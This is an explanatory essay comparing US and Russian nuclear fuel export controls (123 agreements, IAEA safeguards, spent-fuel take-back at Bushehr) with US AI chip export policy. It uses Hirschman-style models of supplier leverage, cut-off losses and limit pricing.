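# Supplier leverage through controlled sales: nuclear fuel and the American AI stack

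## What nuclear and AI suppliers sell

Supplier leverage is the ability to change a buyer's conduct by threatening to stop, delay or worsen supply. It matters most where the goods are dangerous or strategically important and few countries can make them. The government of a country that makes such goods can refuse to let its companies sell them, or it can allow sales on terms that leave the buyer dependent on further deliveries. It can later use that dependence to keep the buyer from doing what the government fears.

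From 1946 the United States refused almost all foreign cooperation on nuclear technology, and from the mid-1950s it sold reactors and fuel to friendly governments under inspection and other conditions. Russia later became a large seller too. Since 2025 American officials and Nvidia, the California company that designs most of the leading AI chips, have made a similar case for selling AI technology. They argue that China will depend on the United States rather than a rival if it buys older American chips, and that other countries will too if they build on American chips, software and models. The difficulty in both trades is that a sale creating dependence also gives the buyer some capability, which it may keep after it stops depending on the seller.

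### Uranium, from the mine to spent fuel

Most power reactors run on uranium, a fairly common metal. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the lighter isotope whose atoms split in a reactor and release heat. Most plants need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, so a good part of the nuclear industry exists to raise that share.

A mill near the mine crushes uranium ore and extracts yellowcake, a powder that is more than 80 per cent uranium. A conversion plant turns the powder into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. An enrichment plant feeds the gas into centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall, so operators can draw off gas richer in uranium-235. A fabrication plant turns this gas into an oxide, presses and bakes it into pellets about a centimetre across, and packs the pellets into long metal tubes. A bundle of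 these tubes makes a fuel assembly, which goes into the reactor. These figures come from *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a short guide by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear power.

A fuel assembly has to fit one type of reactor, so it is not a standard good like oil or coal. *A New Approach to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Hartigan, Hinderstein and colleagues, 2015) estimates that a detailed fuel design takes about five years, most of it for testing and licensing. Operators also usually go back to the plant's original manufacturer for pumps, control systems and the parts inside the reactor vessel, because safety requirements are strict and few other firms make replacements (Bowen and Dabbar, 2022, *Reducing Russian Involvement in Western Nuclear Power Markets*). A company that exports a reactor therefore usually sells decades of fuel,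 parts and service along with it.

Fuel stays in the reactor for three to six years, and about once a year the operator replaces 25 to 30 per cent of it. The spent fuel is about 96 per cent uranium, 3 per cent waste and 1 per cent plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. It is so hot and radioactive that operators keep it under water for years. Some countries then reprocess it by dissolving it and chemically separating the plutonium and uranium, which fabricators can put into new fuel.

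Two of these steps, enrichment and reprocessing, can each also produce the explosive material for a bomb. Hartigan and colleagues point out that producing this material is often the biggest hurdle in a weapons programme.

Enrichment is the less obvious danger, since reactor fuel is only 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 and cannot explode, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. But a country that can enrich its own reactor fuel can already do most of the work of making bomb material. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, a plant has to remove about 825 of the others, which leaves 7 in 175. To get from there to 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 167 more. This count is idealised, because real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way. By the measure engineers use for enrichment work, reaching 4 per cent takes about three-quarters of the work needed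 to reach 90 per cent.

Reprocessing matters because of the amount of plutonium it can separate from spent fuel. Hartigan and colleagues estimate that the world's power reactors discharge about 10,500 tonnes of spent fuel a year, or about 24 tonnes for each of roughly 440 reactors. If plutonium makes up 1 per cent of that fuel, one reactor's yearly discharge contains about 240 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a possible bomb. Plutonium from ordinary power-plant operation is hard to use in weapons, but a determined state could do it.

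A country that has only a reactor and imports its fuel cannot take either route to a bomb. Its fresh fuel is not enriched enough, and its plutonium is inside spent fuel that it has no plant to reprocess. This makes controlled nuclear sales possible, because a supplier can provide a reactor for electricity while withholding enrichment and reprocessing. Few countries have these capabilities. In 2015 Hartigan and colleagues counted only three states with enrichment or reprocessing plants that had never had a weapons programme: Japan, Germany and the Netherlands.

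### Chips, data centres and models

The industry uses the phrase "AI stack" for the layers of a working AI system: chips, data centres, software, models and applications. The chips do many more calculations at once than ordinary processors, which suits the arithmetic inside AI models. Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of them, using lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, and the fast memory beside each processor comes almost entirely from two South Korean companies and one American one. Only a few companies can make such chips, and the memory is also in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

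Because one chip does little on its own, operators install thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, in a data centre with its own power supply, cooling and network links. The owner may keep all the computing capacity for itself or rent some of it out. Renting lets a customer in one country use chips that stay in another, and the owner can end that access.

A model is a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, called parameters or weights. To set these numbers, the developer trains the model by running enormous amounts of text, images or practice tasks through it and adjusting the parameters after each batch so that the next outputs come a little closer to what the developer wants. Training a leading model can occupy many thousands of chips for months. Using a model, known as inference, means calculating an answer to each request without changing the parameters. A single answer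 needs very little computing compared with a training run, but a popular service produces billions of them, so a country that wants to use AI across its economy needs many chips even if it never trains a model.

A developer's control over a finished AI model depends on whether it releases the model file. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Users send requests over a network and get answers back, and the provider can refuse service to a customer or a whole country overnight. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with enough chips can run it, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it.

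AI has no clear equivalent of enrichment and reprocessing, the two sensitive steps in the nuclear fuel cycle. The chips that train a translation system can also train a system that finds weaknesses in computer networks, and often the same model does both. A supplier of AI chips therefore cannot easily sell the harmless part of the technology and hold back the rest. It can vary the quality and number of chips it supplies, and whether the buyer owns or rents them.

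Nvidia also provides, for free, the software that makes its chips useful. CUDA, released in 2007, lets programmers write code that runs across thousands of small processing units at once, and it works only on Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia and outside developers have built many ready-made routines on top of it, such as those for multiplying matrices or passing data between chips during training. A team that moves to another maker's chips has to find or write replacements for these routines, tune them to a different memory layout, and check that its models still train properly. It will probably spend some months with slower machines and unfamiliar bugs.

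Switching away from CUDA is much harder for some users than for others. Most AI programmers write in general frameworks such as PyTorch, which can run on several kinds of chip, so switching may require few changes. Developers at the frontier have a much harder time because they hand-tune code to get the most out of each chip. As with the custom fuel assembly, a buyer can't simply substitute a rival's product for CUDA. But a buyer who has paid for the move owns the new software from then on, and other buyers can often reuse it.

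### From refusal to conditional sale

The United States at first refused to share nuclear technology because it saw no safe way to do so. A 1946 State Department report concluded that peaceful and military atomic work were largely "interchangeable and interdependent", so no country could be trusted with a national programme. It proposed that an international authority run the dangerous parts. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, the United States then proposed a stricter version of the plan to the United Nations, but insisted on keeping its own bombs, nine at the time, until the new system worked. The Soviet Union, already four years into its own bomb project, rejected the plan.

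Meanwhile, the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made it a crime to export fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and barred the new Atomic Energy Commission from supplying any to a foreign government. It also banned exchanging information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that passing on secret data, civilian or military, could be punished by death. The U.S. government also tried to buy up the world's uranium.

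None of this stopped the countries nearest to a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American wartime project and were then shut out, tested its own in October 1952. Both had capable scientists and a government determined to pay for the weapon, so their success is weak evidence of how refusal might have affected a weaker country starting from nothing. Their success also meant the United States was no longer the only possible source of help.

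According to the Arms Control Association, President Dwight Eisenhower gave up secrecy and denial largely because Moscow would soon be able to offer other countries peaceful nuclear assistance, and American officials feared a propaganda defeat, above all in the developing world. He announced the new policy at the United Nations on 8 December 1953, in the speech that gave it its name, *Atoms for Peace*. In the Eisenhower Library's text, he said the American monopoly "ceased to exist several years ago" and that he expected the knowledge to reach other countries in time, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency, which would guard it and allocate it for electricity, medicine and farming.

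The United States did not wait for the agency, which was not set up until 1957. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* made it U.S. policy to share the peaceful benefits of atomic energy with cooperating nations as widely as security allowed. American companies could export reactors only if the buyer's government had first signed an agreement under section 123 of the act, with guarantees against military use. The United States soon had cooperation agreements with more than two dozen countries.

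Eisenhower's officials had commercial and political aims as well as wanting to prevent the spread of weapons, and not all of them liked the policy. When the National Security Council (1955), the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, discussed nuclear power abroad in February 1955, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson worried about cost and security and wanted to delay building plants overseas. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles answered that abandoning the programme would be a disaster for foreign policy and that he dreaded the Soviets getting ahead. Eisenhower sided with Dulles and told the meeting, "Let us not give up our great lead," meaning the lead in peaceful atomic energy. American officials who want the world to build on American AI now make a similar case about competition with China.

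For AI chips, too, the American government started by refusing sales. In October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the most powerful chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and a year later it widened the rules (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The ban was partial, and Nvidia designed slower chips to fit under the limits. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China while the best products stayed with the United States and its allies. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, one of the slower chips, but it reversed itself in July. In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the stronger H200, but not Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

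Nuclear controls mainly sought to stop other countries from acquiring a bomb, while chip controls mainly seek to keep the United States ahead of a rival that already builds advanced AI. A reactor seller can consider its policy a success if the buyer never acquires a bomb, but a chip seller has to consider how much each shipment reduces the US lead.

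## How a buyer's dependence gives a supplier leverage

Both sides gain from a voluntary sale, but one may need it much more than the other. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory of power on that difference in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study of how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade with its smaller neighbours. Any government can order its firms to stop dealing with another country. If that would hurt the other country badly, its leaders will make concessions to prevent it. The less dependent state therefore has influence even while trade runs normally, and may never need to threaten openly.

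Hirschman argued that this influence grows with the partner's gain from the trade, with how long and painful it would be to adjust to an interruption, and with the number of people who live off the trade and will lobby to keep it. Germany paid its eastern neighbours more than the world price for their exports, which gave them more to lose. Hirschman thought a difference in size could be enough without such generosity. If a trade accounts for 40 per cent of a small country's imports but 1 per cent of its large partner's exports, an interruption would cause a crisis in the small country while only inconveniencing its partner.

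In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman criticised his earlier work for describing how a small country's dependence gives a large trading partner leverage without considering how the small country might respond. He argued that the small country's government thinks about its dependence constantly, while the large partner has many other concerns, so the small country may work harder to escape than its partner does to stop it.

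Hirschman wrote about pairs of countries. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, looked at networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. One hub is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without access to it has few good ways to do business abroad. A government with authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. The government can also monitor the hub's traffic, which they call the panopticon effect. Monitoring matters for leverage too, because a supplier can't punish conduct it doesn't know about.

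A government that controls a hub also needs the legal means to use it. The European Union has authority over SWIFT but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, and Farrell and Newman found that the EU could use the system as a weapon only when all its member states agreed. Oil, by contrast, has no single point of control because there are so many sellers. The American government licenses exports of reactors, nuclear fuel and advanced AI chips, so it has the legal means in both trades. The chip industry also has obvious hubs, but some, such as ASML and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, are in other countries whose governments have to cooperate.

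### When a threat works

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) formalizes Hirschman's idea. The buyer can accept the supplier's demand and keep the supply, or refuse and do the best it can without. The most the supplier can demand is the difference between how well off the buyer is with the supply, before meeting any demand, and how well off it would be without it. If the supplier asks for more, the buyer is better off refusing. A supplier can widen the gap by making its goods more useful or by making the buyer worse off without them.

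A small model shows what determines the gap. Let *v* be the value to the buyer, per month, of what the supply provides. Let *R* be the number of months the buyer would need to replace the supplier, and *s* the number of months it could run on its stocks. If the supply is a consumable such as reactor fuel, the buyer lives off its stocks for *s* months and then goes without until the replacement arrives. A cut-off costs it

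*v*(*R* − *s*),

or nothing if the stocks last until the replacement is ready.

The threat can work only if this loss is greater than what the buyer expects to gain from the act the supplier wants to prevent. A government that believes a nuclear weapon will prevent an invasion may accept years of power cuts. The supplier must also be able to bear its own loss of sales, jobs and other customers' goodwill, or the buyer will doubt the threat. Finally, the buyer must believe that complying will keep or restore its supply, because it has no reason to give anything up if it expects to be cut off anyway.

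The Suez crisis of 1956 met all three conditions. Clayton and colleagues recount that speculators were attacking the pound and Britain needed American support for its reserves. Washington threatened to withhold that support unless British troops left the canal zone. A currency collapse would have hurt Britain more than losing the canal, withholding help did the United States little harm, and Britain could expect the money once it withdrew its troops, which it did.

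It is hard to say how often such threats succeed. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) cites a dataset of 1,412 sanctions cases between 1945 and 2005. In 567 of them, a government made a threat but never carried it out. Some of those targets gave in and others resisted, but the totals do not separate the two groups. The most effective threats are also the hardest to find in the record, because when a target complies early, little is recorded.

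### Fuel that burns up and chips that keep working

Suppose, for illustration, that a country would need 36 months to replace its foreign fuel supplier and has 12 months of fuel in store. If the supplier cut it off, the country would lose 24*v*, or two years' worth of everything the fuel provides.

The result depends heavily on which delivery stops. In *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, Neff and Jacoby (1979) estimated how long national reactor fleets could keep running after an interruption without emergency purchases. If natural uranium stopped arriving, most of the major nuclear countries could continue for three to six years, and countries with small programmes for somewhat less. If enrichment stopped, power output might still not fall much for several years. Utilities and governments held large stocks at the time, and each batch of replacement fuel took more than twenty months to get from the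 mine to the reactor, so a lot of material was always on its way. If *s* is 36 months or more and *R* is 36, the threat has no force.

A supplier of finished fuel assemblies has much more leverage, because the assemblies are custom-made. Hartigan and colleagues estimate that a detailed fuel design takes five years. If a new manufacturer needs that long and the utility has one year of fuel, the loss rises to 48*v*. But the buyer can reduce this loss cheaply by storing more assemblies or by paying a second manufacturer to qualify its design in advance.

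Chips need a different calculation, because a chip is more like a generator than like the fuel a generator burns. A buyer that loses its supplier keeps every chip it has installed. Suppose it owns chips of all ages, each of which lasts 60 months, so that one-sixtieth of the fleet wears out every month. After *t* months without deliveries it has lost *t*/60 of its computing power. Over the same 36 months its total loss is

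*v* × 36² / (2 × 60) = 10.8*v*,

which is less than half the figure for fuel, even though this buyer has no spare chips in store.

This assumes that the buyer only wants to keep the computing it already has. If its demand rises steadily and doubles over the three years, a cut-off also deprives it of that growth, which adds 18*v* and brings the total loss to 28.8*v*. The chip loss overtakes the fuel loss once demand grows by about 73 per cent over the three years. If demand doubles every year, the loss is roughly 96*v*. That is probably too high, because it values each additional unit of computing as highly as the first, while a buyer short of chips would drop its least valuable work. Even so, a supplier of durable goods clearly has most of its leverage over a buyer's future plans and rather little over what the buyer is already doing.

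Rented computing is closer to fuel with no stockpile, so *s* is zero and a customer that is cut off loses *v* every month until it finds another source. It may find one quickly if other data centres have spare capacity.

*R* is also harder to estimate for chips than for fuel. Even when another chip is available, *R* includes the time to move software off CUDA and, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out, to retrain engineers. If none is available, *R* includes the time to build factories. The worst case is a buyer that needs leading chips to keep up with a competitor, because it falls further behind every month that the competitor's machines improve, even if its own still run well.

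### When the buyer builds its own source

Most governments plan for a cut-off before it happens, unlike the buyer described so far. Let *p* be the buyer's estimate of the chance of a cut-off, and *K* the extra cost of having its own source instead of continuing to import. A buyer that weighs only money will build its own source when *p* times the loss from a cut-off is greater than *K*.

A large buyer has more reason than a small one to build its own enrichment plant. Suppose a plant costs a country $2.4 billion more than buying the same service abroad. A large buyer gets $500 million of value a month from its fuel, so a cut-off that costs 24*v* would cost it $12 billion. It will build if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 20 per cent. A small buyer, with $50 million a month at stake, would lose $1.2 billion. It won't build even if it is certain of a cut-off, because the plant costs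 twice as much as the loss it prevents. In practice a small country could build a smaller plant, but its research, training and testing costs would not shrink in proportion. It is usually better off finding a second foreign supplier, which shortens *R* without requiring it to build anything.

A supplier's threats raise *p*. Before the first threat, the buyer's government can only guess whether the supplier would use the trade as leverage. Afterwards it knows, and domestic supporters of a national industry have a much stronger argument. If a threat raises the large buyer's *p* from 10 to 25 per cent, its expected loss rises from $1.2 billion to $3 billion and the plant becomes worth building. Other customers learn from the threat too. A supplier can also raise *p* without intending a threat, as the United States did when it stopped accepting new enrichment orders in 1974.

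There is some evidence that governments react this way. In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its American suppliers, and Farrell and Newman judged that this pushed Beijing into a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chipmakers. In 2014, after Western governments had threatened to remove Russia from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Russia then developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), Clayton and colleagues partly attribute the somewhat muted effect of the sweeping financial sanctions after 2022 to this preparation. They also used language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by doing more research and development at home.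 The finding relies on what managers and analysts reported, and by itself does not show how much of that research would have happened anyway.

A new source doesn't have to be large to weaken the supplier. Clayton and colleagues estimate power from the supplier's share of what a buyer spends on an input and from how easily the buyer can use something else. In the standard formula behind such estimates, losing a supplier with a share *w* multiplies the buyer's cost for that input by

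(1 − *w*)^(−1/(*e* − 1)),

where *e* measures how easily the buyer can substitute. With *e* at 3, a middling value chosen only for illustration, the loss of a supplier with a 95 per cent share makes the input 4.5 times as expensive. At 85 per cent the figure is 2.6, and at 75 per cent it is 2. The first ten points of lost share therefore remove more than half of the extra cost, and the next ten remove much less. This is bad news for a near-monopolist, which can keep most of its sales and still lose most of its power.

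*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models buyers who choose their policies before the dominant supplier makes its demands. In the simplest version, the supplier then takes everything a buyer gains from the trade. Buyers foresee that the trade will leave them no better off, so they shut the supplier out completely and it has no power over anyone. If the supplier can bind itself in advance to take only a small share, the buyers keep trading and both sides do better. Buyers leave completely only in the simple version, and in the fuller one they just tend to move away, but the argument for restraint still holds. It also explains why the buyer's belief in continued supply matters so much, since a credible promise lowers *p*.

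Such promises are difficult to make because a government can often undo its own commitments. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) describes the international institutions that the United States built after 1945 as a way of assuring others that it would not unduly exploit its position. It adds that the Trump administration appears to think this system does too little for American interests. A buyer that shares this view of the administration will set *p* higher for every American product, including those that no official has threatened to withhold.

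A country that builds an enrichment plant to escape dependence on a supplier also moves closer to a bomb, a danger that does not arise when a country develops its own payment system. Neff and Jacoby warned in 1979 that insecure fuel supply gave countries a reason to build enrichment and reprocessing plants, and that suppliers were making buyers feel less secure by attaching new conditions intended to stop the spread of weapons. A supplier's threat can therefore stop one forbidden act and still speed up the investment that makes the next one possible.

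### Selling cheaply to keep rivals out

A supplier can also raise *K*, the other side of the buyer's calculation. If imports are cheap, good and plentiful, a domestic alternative has to lose a lot of money before it can compete. In what economists call limit pricing, the established seller sets its price just low enough that a newcomer's investment would not pay off. It gives up some profit on each sale to keep the market.

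In another invented example, a chip company would have to spend $10 billion to bring a rival chip to market. It expects to sell a million chips a year for four years and to pay $6,000 to make each one. The investment adds $2,500 per chip when spread over four million chips, so the company needs a price of $8,500 to break even. An established seller that makes an equally good chip for $4,000 might like to charge $12,000, but the newcomer would enter the market at that price. By charging $8,400, the established seller keeps the newcomer out and still earns $4,400 on every chip.

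Limit pricing works well against private firms, which invest to make a profit. It also works on private customers. A cloud company that buys the cheaper foreign chip saves money, while the country as a whole bears most of the harm from becoming dependent. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, argue that a powerful country can use this difference when it makes demands, because foreign firms give less weight than their government does to the wider consequences of giving in.

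A state that invests for security, by contrast, will cover the newcomer's losses as long as they are smaller than the harm it expects from a cut-off. At a price of $8,400, those losses are only $100 a chip, or $400 million in total, which is a small subsidy for a large government. If the state expects $10 billion of harm, the established seller would have to cut its price to $6,000 to make the subsidy not worthwhile. If it expects $20 billion, the price would have to fall to $3,500, which is less than the chip costs to make, so the seller would need a subsidy too.

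Low prices also encourage customers to buy more and build more of their business on the product, so a cut-off would hurt them more. This increases the supplier's leverage, but it also gives the buyer's government a stronger reason to want an alternative. The government can pay its own companies to use a domestic chip, which helps the chip improve as more programmers write software for it. It can also forbid them to buy the foreign chip, in which case the foreign seller's price no longer matters.

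Limit pricing also requires the seller to meet demand. If a supplier sets low prices but withholds its best products or limits how many it delivers, a rival can start a business by selling to the customers the supplier leaves unserved. This is a particular problem for a government that wants to keep a buyer dependent but also fears what the buyer will do with the goods, because the more it withholds for safety, the more demand it leaves for a rival to meet.

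## The terms attached to nuclear sales

Nuclear suppliers sell reactors and fuel fairly freely but try to control what the buyer does with them. The controls are set out in an agreement between the two governments, export licences, an inspection agreement with the IAEA, and fuel contracts. A few of the terms keep dangerous material or equipment away from the buyer. Others only help inspectors notice misuse. Many do neither, but make certain acts a breach of the agreement, which gives the supplier legal grounds to stop supplying. These terms deter a buyer only if losing the supply would hurt it.

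### The agreement and the export licence

A country that wants an American reactor first signs a 123 agreement with the United States. The agreement sets the conditions for trade but does not oblige anyone to buy or sell. China signed one in 1985, but American companies could not get licences under it until March 1998, because Congress first wanted assurances about China's non-proliferation policies. Kerr and Nikitin (2026) give this history in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a guide for members of Congress, and count more than 20 such agreements with individual countries.

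The terms were few at first. Under the 1954 law, a buyer had to keep to the agreed safeguards, use nothing for weapons or other military purposes, and transfer nothing to others except as agreed (Nephew 2020, *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements*). Then in 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which left section 123 with nine requirements. The table lists them, in the order of the U.S. Code, as they apply to a buyer without nuclear weapons.

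| Requirement | Effect if the buyer's government wants a bomb |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on everything supplied, and on nuclear material made with it, for as long as the buyer has it | Detects misuse |
| IAEA safeguards on all the buyer's peaceful nuclear activity, as a condition of continued supply | Detects misuse; refusal is grounds for a cut-off |
| No use for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose | Grounds for a cut-off |
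| A US right to require return if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends IAEA safeguards | A legal claim, useful only if the buyer cooperates |
| No transfer to anyone else without US consent | Grounds for a cut-off |
| Adequate physical security | None; it prevents theft by others |
| No enrichment or reprocessing of the material without US approval | Grounds for a cut-off, possibly years before a bomb |
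| US approval of any place that stores plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Grounds for a cut-off |
| The same terms for any plant or material that the buyer makes with sensitive American know-how | Extends the other terms to copies |

The first requirement continues even if the agreement expires or either government ends it: the buyer must keep safeguards on the American reactor and all the plutonium it has produced. The second is weaker because the buyer accepts inspection of its other plants only as a condition of further supply. A buyer that no longer wants American goods can drop that obligation to the United States, though a treaty may still require the same inspections.

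The right of return would be hard to use. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, one contributor calls it unrealistic to expect a violator to hand back what it received. The supplier cannot ship a working power station home, and it would need the owner's help to remove the radioactive fuel.

Congress gets 90 days to review an ordinary agreement, counting only days when it is in session or on a short break. The agreement takes effect unless Congress passes a law to block it. The president can veto that law, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses. The president may exempt a buyer from any of the nine requirements, but the agreement then takes effect only if Congress votes to approve it.

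After the agreement, each export needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which applies tests that largely repeat the agreement's terms. The executive branch must also judge that the sale would not be "inimical to the common defense and security". Refusing a licence keeps the goods from leaving the United States. Because a reactor needs fresh fuel for decades, the buyer has to keep passing these tests long after the reactor is built. The 1978 Act also applied the test of whole-country safeguards to existing customers, after a grace period. Several resented the change, including India, whose Tarapur power station ran on American fuel.

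American law also specifies in advance which acts end supply. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the United States must stop nuclear exports to a buyer without recognised nuclear weapons if that buyer explodes a nuclear device, ends or seriously violates IAEA safeguards, or keeps up work of direct use for a bomb. The United States must also cut off any buyer that seriously breaks its agreement or helps a country without recognised nuclear weapons towards a bomb. But the president can waive the cut-off for the sake of non-proliferation or national security, and Congress has 60 days to object. A buyer that matters to Washington for other reasons may therefore doubt that it would be cut off.

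### Inspecting one plant or a whole country

Safeguards originally applied only to the goods sold. Inspectors, at first American and from the 1960s mostly from the IAEA, checked the reactor a supplier had delivered, its fuel and the plutonium in that fuel. The inspectors had no right to inspect a second reactor that the buyer built with its own resources, even if it was next door.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, changed this for most countries. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they could keep buying with inspections only at individual facilities until their suppliers required broader safeguards. The United States did so in 1978, and the other main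 suppliers followed in 1992.

The inspectors' work resembles an audit. A plant's operator reports how much material it holds, and inspectors visit to count items, compare serial numbers and take measurements. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. This works well at a power reactor, where the fuel comes in large numbered assemblies. In a reprocessing plant, the plutonium runs through pipes in solution, and small measurement errors add up. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures the flow to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA considers enough for a possible bomb. This is one reason suppliers would rather withhold such plants than sell them under inspection.

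Whole-country safeguards also have a gap, because inspectors routinely go only where a government has declared nuclear material. In the 1980s Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site the IAEA regularly visited. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement under which a government declares much more and lets inspectors into places it has not declared as nuclear. By September 2026 the protocol was in force for 146 countries. Kerr and Nikitin find that Argentina and Brazil are the only countries with a 123 agreement but no Additional Protocol. American law does not require the protocol for a 123 agreement.

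Inspection of either kind can reveal that material is missing, but it can't stop a country from taking it. The IAEA's traditional goal is to notice within three months if 8 kilograms of plutonium in spent fuel goes missing, because a prepared country would need about that long to turn it into a weapon. Other governments then have very little time to decide what to do.

### Fuel contracts and consent rights

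Once the agreement is in force, the buyer's power company signs its fuel contracts. It can order finished fuel assemblies from the firm that built the reactor, as most of Russia's customers do, or buy uranium, conversion and enrichment separately and have a fabricator assemble the fuel. In 2012, the United Arab Emirates' nuclear company signed contracts worth about $3 billion over 15 years with six suppliers from several countries, so no single government could cut off all its uranium.

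Consent rights apply no matter who sells the fuel. If a utility puts Kazakh uranium, enriched in France, into an American-built reactor, it still needs American approval to reprocess the spent fuel. A buyer that no longer depends on American deliveries is still bound by the American consent right, but it has less to fear from ignoring it because the United States has less left to withhold.

The United States can decide each request to reprocess spent fuel separately or give consent in advance. Japan made its first request in August 1978, when it wanted to send spent fuel to Britain. Washington agreed, and decided later requests one at a time until a new agreement in 1988 gave Japan consent for 30 years. India's 2008 agreement allows reprocessing in principle, but only after India builds a new plant under IAEA safeguards. Before approving reprocessing at a new plant, American officials must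 give most weight to what the law calls "timely warning", meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the buyer could make a bomb.

If a supplier has the right to approve or refuse reprocessing, a buyer seeking a weapon has to violate the agreement earlier. Without that right, the buyer could legally separate tonnes of plutonium under inspection and commit its first violation when it was weeks from a weapon. When consent is required, reprocessing without permission is already a violation, and a new plant takes years to build. Advance consent gives up most of this benefit in return for the buyer's confidence. By the early 2020s Japan owned about 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France.

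### Who keeps the spent fuel

In the 1950s the United States often leased nuclear fuel instead of selling it. The first agreement under Atoms for Peace, with Turkey in 1955, provided for the lease of up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235 for a research reactor, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent. The American government still owned the fuel, charged for its use and for what the reactor consumed, and took back the rest, including the plutonium it contained. Leasing suited small reactors and matched the rules at home, where the government also owned all enriched uranium. Congress ended that monopoly in 1964, and power companies came to own their fuel, including after it was spent. Under the U.S. Code the government may still buy unused material back from foreign customers, but that right gives it much less control than ownership did.

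A 1,000-megawatt reactor discharges 20 to 25 tonnes of spent fuel each year. That fuel contains 180 to 250 kilograms of plutonium, or 22 to 31 times the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold. The threshold includes an allowance for manufacturing losses; the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms.

Take-back is one of the few terms that prevent misuse, because a buyer cannot reprocess fuel it no longer has. The fuel cannot be returned immediately, since it has to cool for years before it can travel. If a reactor discharges 25 tonnes of spent fuel a year and ships each batch after five years, about 1.25 tonnes of plutonium is always on the site. Without take-back, the site would accumulate 10 tonnes of plutonium in 40 years.

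The Soviet Union made the return of spent fuel a normal part of the sale. Customers in Eastern Europe and Finland cooled the fuel in ponds for a few years and then sent it back, and the Soviet Union kept both the plutonium and the waste. Most buyers liked this because they had no waste to bury. It became less attractive in the 1990s, when Russia asked for much more money. Finland stopped its shipments in 1996, after its parliament decided that Finnish nuclear waste should stay in Finland.

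Russia attached the same condition to Bushehr, a reactor on Iran's Gulf coast that a German contractor had abandoned after the 1979 revolution. In 1995 Russia agreed to finish it for about $800 million. The United States objected, and Russia promised it would take the spent fuel away, according to Kucia in *Russia, Iran Finalize Spent Fuel Agreement*. Iran first rejected the clause, then settled terms at the end of 2002 without signing them. The two countries signed on 27 February 2005, and the Arms Control Association reported that Russia would supply fuel for ten years and Iran would return it after use.

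Iran also had to pay for the return of the spent fuel, which Nuclear Engineering International expected in around ten years. The magazine estimated the fuel supply at about 100 tonnes. The delivery schedule was confidential, but a Russian spokesman quoted in DW's *Iran Signs Russian Nuclear Deal* said no fuel would arrive until the reactor was ready for it. Kerr's *Russia, Iran Sign Deal to Fuel Bushehr Reactor* gave a revised delivery date of March 2007. The first fuel arrived in December 2007, and the plant joined the grid in 2011.

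The contract did not restrict enrichment, and Iran was building its own centrifuge plant at Natanz. Returning spent fuel to Russia still mattered because the fuel offered a separate route to a bomb, although Digges (2005), writing for the environmental group Bellona, thought Iran's uranium plans had made its return "somewhat academic". The contract also weakened Iran's explanation for Natanz, because with Russia supplying all of Bushehr's fuel, Iran had no working power reactor that needed Iranian enrichment.

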